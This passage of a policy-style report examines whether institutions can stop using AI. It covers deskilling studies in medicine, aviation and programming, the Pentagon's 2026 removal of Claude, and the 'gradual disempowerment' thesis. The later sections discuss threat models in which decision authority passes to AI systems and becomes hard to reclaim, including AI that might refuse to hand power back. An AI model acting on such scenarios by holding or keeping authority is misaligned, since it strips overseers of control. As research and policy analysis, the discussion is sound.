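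If AI caused the whole fall, doctors who went back to unaided work would have found adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients than before. That is a serious loss and would count as dependence, but the hospitals could still have gone back the next day.

### Lost skill or lost effort?

Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Lost concentration might come back within days of removing the AI, sooner than lost skill would.

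People can start making less effort very soon after they begin using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to people recruited online. One group solved 12 problems with access to GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, in a sidebar, then lost access without warning for the last three. That group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while a group that had worked unaided throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

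In that first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could solve them by asking for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they tested everyone unaided beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints, but participants had chosen how to use it.

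These results probably reflect willingness to try rather than lost skill, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, whereas a doctor or a benefits assessor has stronger reasons to make an effort.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to showing whether doctors can return to working without AI, because it tested them after the AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

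| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival research teams.

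For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate was 31 per cent lower odds, on a somewhat different measure. A lasting fall that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people who get little from a tool may never rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but their first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

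### Which skills pilots keep

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews evidence from airline pilots, who have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Wider research on skill retention has also found that people lose skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical tasks.

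A pilot's work is partly physical, but deciding a disability claim, auditing accounts or drafting a judgment is almost entirely cognitive. If the pattern seen in pilots carries over, the skills most public institutions need are the kind that fades faster.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flight experience was. A veteran who has rarely flown by hand this year may therefore do worse than a junior colleague who has done so often. This is a correlation, and pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

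In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up this skill and could not easily find out how often they practised it. US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and the industry continues to train them in simulators, so aviation is not an example of an industry that can no longer do without automation. The record therefore covers what fades in individual pilots while their employers maintain some practice, but not what happens if an institution stops maintaining it.

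### Programmers who never learned

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on whether using AI keeps people from acquiring new skills. In this randomised trial, 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience, worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

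Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group that worked unaided. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, probably because people who worked unaided ran into more errors and had to fix them.

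Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and their members may have differed from the start. The trial also covers only about an hour's work and a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month with the library.

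In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. These were online workers with little at stake, but an agency that asks its staff to keep in practice without AI might have the same problem.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result, in which Bastani and colleagues randomised about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with AI did 48 per cent better than the others during practice, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues add that a version of the AI designed as a tutor reduced some of this harm.

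AI can also teach. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which an AI tool helped novices who dealt with customers to work more like the best performers. Those who followed its suggestions more often learned faster, even when the tool was unavailable. The faster learners may have been more conscientious workers who paid more attention to the suggestions, but the result would be hard to explain if AI always prevented learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though this was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

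All of these studies are of individuals. An institution can cope with a few programmers who don't understand a library as long as they still have colleagues who can teach them.

### The supply of future experts

An institution can also run short of experts because it hires fewer beginners. In the August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

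Remote work could produce a similar gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are computer jobs that people can also do from home. If senior staff are rarely in the office, beginners are harder to train, and employers may hire fewer of them. Remote work spread in 2020, well before ChatGPT, but employers may have taken years to adjust their hiring. Comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work people do from home would help separate the two explanations.

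*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review submitted to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, cites a 27.5 per cent fall in the employment of US computer programmers since 2023 as a sign that AI is removing entry-level jobs. That fall also reflects interest rates, outsourcing and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, so the figure can't isolate AI's effect.

Suppose the 19 per cent gap is entirely due to AI, and the benefits agency cuts its recruitment by the same proportion. With 480 assessors whose careers last 24 years, it normally hires 20 a year. After ten years of hiring 19 per cent fewer, it would be short of 38 assessors, or about 8 per cent of its staff, and could probably manage. But it would have hired 162 people in those ten years who learned the job with AI. If none of them could decide a claim unaided, the agency would be short of 200 assessors who could, or about 42 per cent.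 Employment figures would show only the smaller shortage. An estimate for a real institution would need to combine hiring data with tests of what the new recruits can do by themselves, and nobody seems to have done this.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some skill losses don't matter much. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because people can easily correct syntax mistakes with an AI query or a web search. They expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI improves. They tested debugging and code reading because people need these skills to check what an AI has written.

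A test score can show that people have lost a skill but not whether their institution still needs it, which depends on what the institution would have to do if the AI failed. US nuclear regulations, for example, require reactor operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, although an operator may never face a real one. An institution that never expects to work without AI could call nearly every unaided skill obsolete, but this would no longer be true if the AI failed. Falling employment is similarly ambiguous, because employers may be hiring fewer beginners for work that people no longer need to do.

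The history of technology also gives some reason for calm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few worrying studies of AI with a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. When a skill really has become unnecessary, losing it is not evidence of lock-in, because there is no better arrangement to go back to.

### How quickly does skill come back?

Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence they review establishes how long people must train to restore a skill they have lost under automation. *AI as Teammate* calls the remedy straightforward in principle, since people need only resume the practice that AI displaced, but this leaves open how long they need to practise.

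Under US nuclear regulations, reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. The 40-hour figure is a legal requirement, not a measurement of how long relearning takes. It applies to operators who have missed some practice but work in a plant where colleagues have kept theirs up and can supervise.

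We could perhaps learn more from the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues report one average for each doctor's whole final phase, so a dip in the first two weeks could be averaged out by the later examinations. Putting the results in chronological order might show whether there was a dip and how long it lasted.

A proper test would measure how well experienced people work unaided before they adopt AI, again after years of regular use, and then every few weeks as they practise without it. It would also measure colleagues who never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials would settle much of the argument about colonoscopy. An agency or hospital that wanted to know how hard it would be to go back to working without AI would still have to try it, for instance by withdrawing AI from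 one department for several months and recording how long its staff took to reach their old standard.

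## Changing an AI supplier and leaving AI altogether

In February 2026 the US government ordered the Department of Defense to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems. Analysts and programmers across the department used Claude in their daily work, and a war with Iran began the day after the order. The department says the removal took about seven months. The case illustrates supplier lock-in, the difficulty of changing from one AI provider to another. It provides much less evidence about whether the department could work without AI, because other companies' models took over most of Claude's work.

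### The ties to a supplier

Replacing an AI model can be quick, but changing everything the institution has built around it is slow. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, says that swapping one model for another is simple.

Suppose the benefits agency wants a new supplier for its claims system. Its programmers have to adapt the interfaces that the agency's other software uses to send files to the model and read the answers. Staff also have to test the 300 prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) they have written, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. If each takes half a day to test and correct, all 300 take 150 working days, or six weeks for a team of five. Converting an archive that only the old supplier's product can read would take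 extra time.

Security certification is harder to speed up, because hiring more programmers does little to shorten it. If approval takes a year and the agency may not test the new model on real claims before then, the change takes 58 weeks, 52 of them spent waiting. An agency that already had approval for a second model could finish in six weeks. So the choices an institution makes while it is still happy with its supplier partly determine how locked in it will be later.

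Staff habits also make it harder to change supplier. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people learn by trial and error which outputs to check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that she expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, early in the change. People would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A new model could therefore lead to more errors at first even if it was just as good.

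Some of an institution's ties to an AI supplier are hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud service. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the AI inventories of 20 civilian agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. That is almost certainly an undercount, since about 100 Treasury engineers used Anthropic's products but the department's inventory did not mention Claude.

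### How Claude became part of the Pentagon's work

Anthropic gained a long lead in classified work by becoming, in late 2024, the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's certification requirements. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that, according to officials, Claude was the only leading model cleared for some top-secret work, so teams that needed AI for that work had no comparable alternative.

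In March 2026, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for an article published in Military Times. They described Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so to replace Claude, Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also used Claude Code widely to write software, and some had built agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to search very large amounts of data.

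Claude's main military task was to summarise intelligence reports and look for patterns in them faster than an analyst could, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Kahn said it was more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a system acting by itself, and that it had no connection to weapons. Its summaries could still affect what people chose to strike. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in Iran, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis.

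### A deadline that moved twice

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited such surveillance and that internal policy restricted such weapons. When talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign companies.

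Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out on 27 February, which would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior leaders a memo telling them to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. That moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which revealed the second memo, notes that Davies had dropped the first memo's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk.

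People lower in the hierarchy had much less time. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, and it was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. That left 54 days, although some contractors had received earlier notices. Contractors spent part of that time searching for uses of Claude, because a company may not know which of its suppliers rely on it.

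Davies reserved the right to grant exemptions for use after the deadline. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would consider them only for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", and any unit that applied had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A list of the applications would be valuable evidence of which tasks the department thought it could not move.

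### How long the change took

Estimates of the time needed varied widely. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026) cites an estimate from the news site Defense One that replacing Claude's capabilities could take three months or longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving the work in Iran. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

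The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's order. If that is right, the whole change took a little over half the time in Saunders's lower estimate. He may have been wrong, or the department may have approved the replacements unusually fast. He was also describing the replacement of one system with another, whereas the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which may have needed less scrutiny. Public reports don't show which explanation is right, so other institutions should not assume that they could do the same in seven months.

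Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay, because some people who could have moved sooner chose to wait. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors were weighing a quick move to OpenAI, Google or xAI against removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it. Others moved quickly. By 20 March, the officer in charge of a Marine Corps project had told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

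### What officials and users said

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026) reports his claim in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* but does not say what he was counting. Moving 90 per cent of users would be a very different achievement from moving 90 per cent of systems or queries, especially if the remaining tenth was the hardest to move.

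Michael also said the department was on track to finish by the end of September. The BBC later asked the department whether it still used Claude, because several people had said in interviews that it did. An official replied on 5 October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a full reprint of the BBC's report, also gives the contrary accounts of former defence officials and contractors, several of whom spoke anonymously.

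| Question | Named officials and official statements | Mostly anonymous staff, former officials and contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Was Claude still in Maven? | All the Maven work had moved "months ago" (September) | Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, and analysts used it there for intelligence work (October) |
| When did use end? | The department had ceased to use Anthropic's products (5 October) | The department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran |
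| Were the replacements as good? | Users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster (September) | Claude was "the best", and Grok often gave inconsistent answers (March) |

The two accounts of Maven can both be true if the late use of Claude happened outside Maven, since the BBC's sources did not say that all of that use went through the system. The accounts of quality are six months apart, and the companies updated their models in between. Michael had an obvious interest in showing that the order had worked, while the contractor who praised Claude may have had to do the work of replacing it.

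If the BBC's sources are right, the department missed the deadlines of 27 August and 2 September. It may still have met the final one, 29 September. That was the Tuesday of the week in which the sources said people were still using Claude, so they may have been describing its last permitted days. Kahn told the BBC that the time the removal took showed that such systems are not "plug and play".

Michael later gave a narrower answer than the October statement. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, he replied that the Pentagon did not use it for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do. This leaves room for other uses, such as office work or research, though he may have been speaking loosely.

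### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that it did not meet the requirements of the law at issue in that case, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system.

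On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a second law that covers tampering by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. That reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, because every developer's training affects what its model will and won't do.

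The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling blocks the broader ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption to their operations. They have to change supplier because of a dispute between the department and Claude's developer.

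The litigation was still open in late November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic won, the department could use Claude again but would not have to. By then its staff would have built new workflows on other models, and they would have to rebuild them to switch back.

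### Why some civilian agencies moved easily

Trump's order also applied to civilian agencies, and some complied within days. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and that moving them had "proceeded easily". They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing Grok. The Office of Personnel Management, which was still testing Claude, stopped using it shortly after the announcement, and a spokeswoman expected no effect on the agency's work.

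The State Department was ordered to remove Claude from StateChat, an internal chatbot that thousands of staff use to summarise, draft and translate. The department had built StateChat on several models, and a source who knew the system told FedScoop that the order showed this had been the right choice. Both StateChat and Maven use Palantir's software, so Palantir's involvement alone can't explain why the Pentagon found the change so hard.

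NASA had a smaller system but possibly a harder problem. It used Claude in a pilot chatbot at one research centre and planned to use it in another chatbot for sensitive but unclassified information. It was unclear whether either chatbot had another model to fall back on, though NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services evidently found it easier to switch off general access to Claude, which it did at once, than to find everything else that used the model. It then told its divisions to identify which of their systems depended on Claude and what could replace them.

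How hard it is for an institution to change AI supplier seems to depend less on how much it uses a model than on what it has built on it and whether it has permission to use another. Treasury's engineers used Claude to write code, and they kept that code when they changed assistants. It was in programming languages that any rival assistant can read. The Pentagon's developers used Claude Code too, but some stood to lose agents they had built on it. Treasury's engineers could also start using alternatives immediately, whereas a replacement on the Pentagon's classified networks first had to pass a security review.

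The evidence from civilian agencies is thin, however. FedScoop published its article soon after the ban, and the Treasury spokesman had an incentive to report a smooth change. The State Department source praised StateChat's design before anyone could know whether the remaining models did the work equally well. None of these agencies was using Claude to fight a war, and translation errors are usually easier to correct than targeting errors.

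Price probably had little to do with the difference. Anthropic had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year each, so none of them was giving up a large investment in licences. An agency could still spend a considerable amount on leaving, nearly all of it on staff time, rebuilding and approvals.

### The Pentagon kept using AI

The department changed supplier under difficult conditions, so its lock-in to that supplier was costly but could be broken. The case offers little evidence about lock-in to AI itself, because the department never tried to do without AI. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and two of the BBC's sources said OpenAI's tools had spread more widely in some military departments in recent months.

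The department seems to have widened its use of AI during the change. By September its general platform, GenAI.mil, offered ChatGPT and Grok, and a task force was teaching sailors to build AI agents. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. But this is one manager's rule, and the reports include no count of users or queries before and after the change. Another official complained that work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude on his home computer took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox.

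The nearest thing to a test of working without AI was brief. In March an official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand for information that Claude used to find. So people could still do at least some of this work, though the official thought the change wasteful. Reuters does not report how much longer the work took, how many mistakes people made or how many tasks had gone back to spreadsheets. A department that wanted to know how hard it would be to go back to working without AI could have measured all of these while it waited for new models.

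Even good figures from March would have been a poor guide to a later return to working without AI. Anthropic had held clearance for classified work for less than a year and a half, and many of the analysts must have learned their jobs before Claude arrived. After ten years, a department would have far fewer such people. If Montgomery's figures are right, taking AI away would also force commanders either to find many more analysts or to consider far fewer than 1,000 targets a day. Some commanders would call considering fewer targets a loss of capability, while critics of the war might welcome it.

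By contrast, Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors, and that the department's first aim was now to have several. This is sensible protection against one company's failure or refusal, but it may make the department more dependent on AI in general. When one model fails, staff can turn to another, so they have fewer occasions to do the work themselves. A department with four interchangeable suppliers could lose, without noticing, the practice that outages provided in the simulations by Park and colleagues, unless it set aside time for staff to work without AI.

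### When the supplier withdraws

The Pentagon decided to leave Anthropic, so it could set the deadline, move it twice and allow exemptions. A customer may have none of these options when its supplier is the one that decides to leave. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. It proposed an end date of 12 November, 76 days later. The decision affected which models Cursor's customers could use, although they had no part in the sale that led to it.

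Seventy-six days is very little time to change suppliers unless another approved model is ready. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier gave it about the same notice, 11 weeks, and a replacement took 26 weeks to test and certify. For 15 weeks the agency would have only its 120 assessors, and its backlog would grow by 9,000 claims a week, to 135,000. If a second model were already approved and tested, there might be no backlog. In this example, supplier lock-in forces the agency to work temporarily without AI, even though it doesn't want to give it up, and so exposes how well it can work unaided.

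A supplier can also withdraw part of a service by refusing certain uses. In 2025 Anthropic refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti reports that this was a particular problem for some contractors because no other leading model was cleared for their work. An institution with only one certified supplier has to accept that supplier's limits, persuade it to change them or give up the use.

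Michael regards such limits as a supply risk. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms excluded weapons development and battlefield management, which are much of what the military and its contractors do. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, see a greater risk in punishing a company for its limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises their October brief. They argue that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if the department can exclude them for any safeguard it dislikes, and that the government could lose access to capable models such as Claude Mythos, which is especially good at finding security flaws. A refusal that denies an official a service may also protect citizens from an abuse of power.

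## How decision authority passes to AI systems and why it is hard to take back

An institution that can easily change its AI supplier may still leave more of its decisions to AI every year. This can happen as officials hand over one task at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the people who used to decide have little effect on the result. It doesn't require an AI system to seize power or anyone to plan to give it away.

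*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep it that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without human work and thought. They argue that this need for people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

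### Why governments have needed their people

A state needs people to pay taxes, work as officials and serve as soldiers. It can't use force on everyone all the time, so it relies mostly on their willingness. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of what citizens now regard as their rights. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend the vote. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies after about two generations. Even a dictator needs people to run the police, and they may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

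AI could remove much of a government's need for people's cooperation. Automated surveillance and weapons would refuse an order only if their developers had built them to. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on people's work. A hypothetical government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages and spending. If people who pay a quarter of those taxes stopped in protest, the government would lose 20 billion and would probably have to negotiate. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and people paid only 10 billion, the same protest would cost the government 2.5 billion, and it could wait for the protest to end.

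The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people there take less part in politics, while the government has money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they no longer need. Pensioners can vote, but they also benefit because today's workers expect to retire one day. If almost nobody's labour were needed, people would have only their votes, and it is unclear whether those would be enough to keep up the spending.

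Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, so the process they fear was not visible in that figure when they wrote. A large fall in labour's share would support their argument if governments also became less responsive to voters, but their central premise would look wrong if governments went on serving people as before.

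### The pressure to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to shift decisions to AI, because a company that has people closely supervise its AI will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and will lose to it. Armies and governments face similar pressure from other states. Employers also have reasons to prefer AI to human staff. AI is easy to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

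The expectation of AI can be enough to start the process. A ministry that expects AI to draft its laws in five years has little reason to train a new drafter now. Five years later, it is short of drafters and needs the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Keeping a person in every team may do little to stop important work from drifting away from what people value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people lose influence when they use language models, considers teams of people and AI whose work expresses different values than the work of people alone. If such teams are more efficient, they could take over important work, which would then express those different values.

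Competition pushes some institutions to delegate decisions to AI much more strongly than others. An army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose a war. A slow court keeps most of its cases, although companies may take their disputes to private arbitrators. A benefits agency has no competitor, and the pressure on it comes from a finance ministry that sees a neighbouring region settling claims for less money. AI may also appeal to ministers because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, a well-controlled system takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own. A ministry can drop its demand for savings more easily than an army can ignore its enemy, so the claim that institutions must delegate or disappear fits armies and companies better than courts and agencies. If institutions facing little competition handed over decisions as fast as those facing a lot, competition could not be the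 main cause.

### Remedies that move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm, even though it might also let the state correct the economy or public opinion correct the state. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies that profit from replacing people would have a reason to do the same.

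Solving one problem can also create a weakness elsewhere. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can buy food and pay the rent, but they rely more heavily on a government that needs them less because it no longer depends on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably and still vote, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. In the worst outcome, people can no longer secure basic necessities, and humanity may die out. This outcome is far more speculative, and people can worry about courts and ministries depending on AI without believing it will happen.

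In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research organisation, gives three reasons why a loss of decision authority to AI might be irreversible. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision processes at once would be expensive and complicated. Lost skills and the cost of removal could keep an institution dependent on AI long before any AI system was able to refuse to hand power back.

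### Can parliaments take decisions back?

Voters can elect a parliament that forbids the delegation, and this works well if the institution can still do the job. The agency bound by the one-day rule could go back to human decisions as soon as parliament repealed the rule. But if parliament ordered the agency with only 120 assessors to go back too, people stuck in the backlog would soon complain to members of parliament.

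Kulveit and colleagues raise two other difficulties. The more useful a forbidden AI is, the more an institution gains by evading the law, for instance by having an official sign whatever the AI proposes. And a country that restricts AI when others don't may fall behind them. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Voters may also not know that an AI system holds authority they might want to take back. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that the US public can vote out a president who takes too many risks, and that other elected bodies can restrain one. Decisions by AI systems may escape much of this oversight, and people may be unable to find out what a system did or why. Voters could still remove the minister who installed the system, but without that information they may not know they have a reason to.

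We could learn a lot if a parliament ordered an institution to return decisions from AI to humans. If the institution did so within a couple of years and didn't revert, Kulveit and colleagues would have underestimated elected governments' ability to take authority back. If the deadline were repeatedly extended, or officials approved hundreds of AI decisions an hour, that would suggest humans had not really regained authority. The Pentagon's removal of Claude didn't test this, because the department went on using AI.

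### Strikes, riots and uneven adoption

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out opposing forces, and he gives most weight to organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have bargained and gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did.

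Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. A global loss of human influence would require these different systems to fail in similar ways. Expectations could also change the outcome. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which hopes and fears about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists.

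His criticism exposes a real gap, because Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops but don't say how strong each one is or at what point it would become dangerous. But naming opposing mechanisms doesn't show that they are stronger, and Jedlička grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Differences between countries help only if slow adopters can prosper beside fast ones, which the argument from competition denies. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI could let a state predict and stop unrest. This is plausible for some states, but nobody knows how well it would work against a large movement.

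Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that failed unrest might even strengthen the existing order. A revolt after thirty years could remove the AI from a ministry but could not bring back the staff who knew how to do the work. His case would be much stronger if a country kept people in charge of important decisions for a decade without falling behind its neighbours. It would be weaker if strikes and protests won rules that employers dropped a few years later because of the cost.

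### Counting the groups that can win

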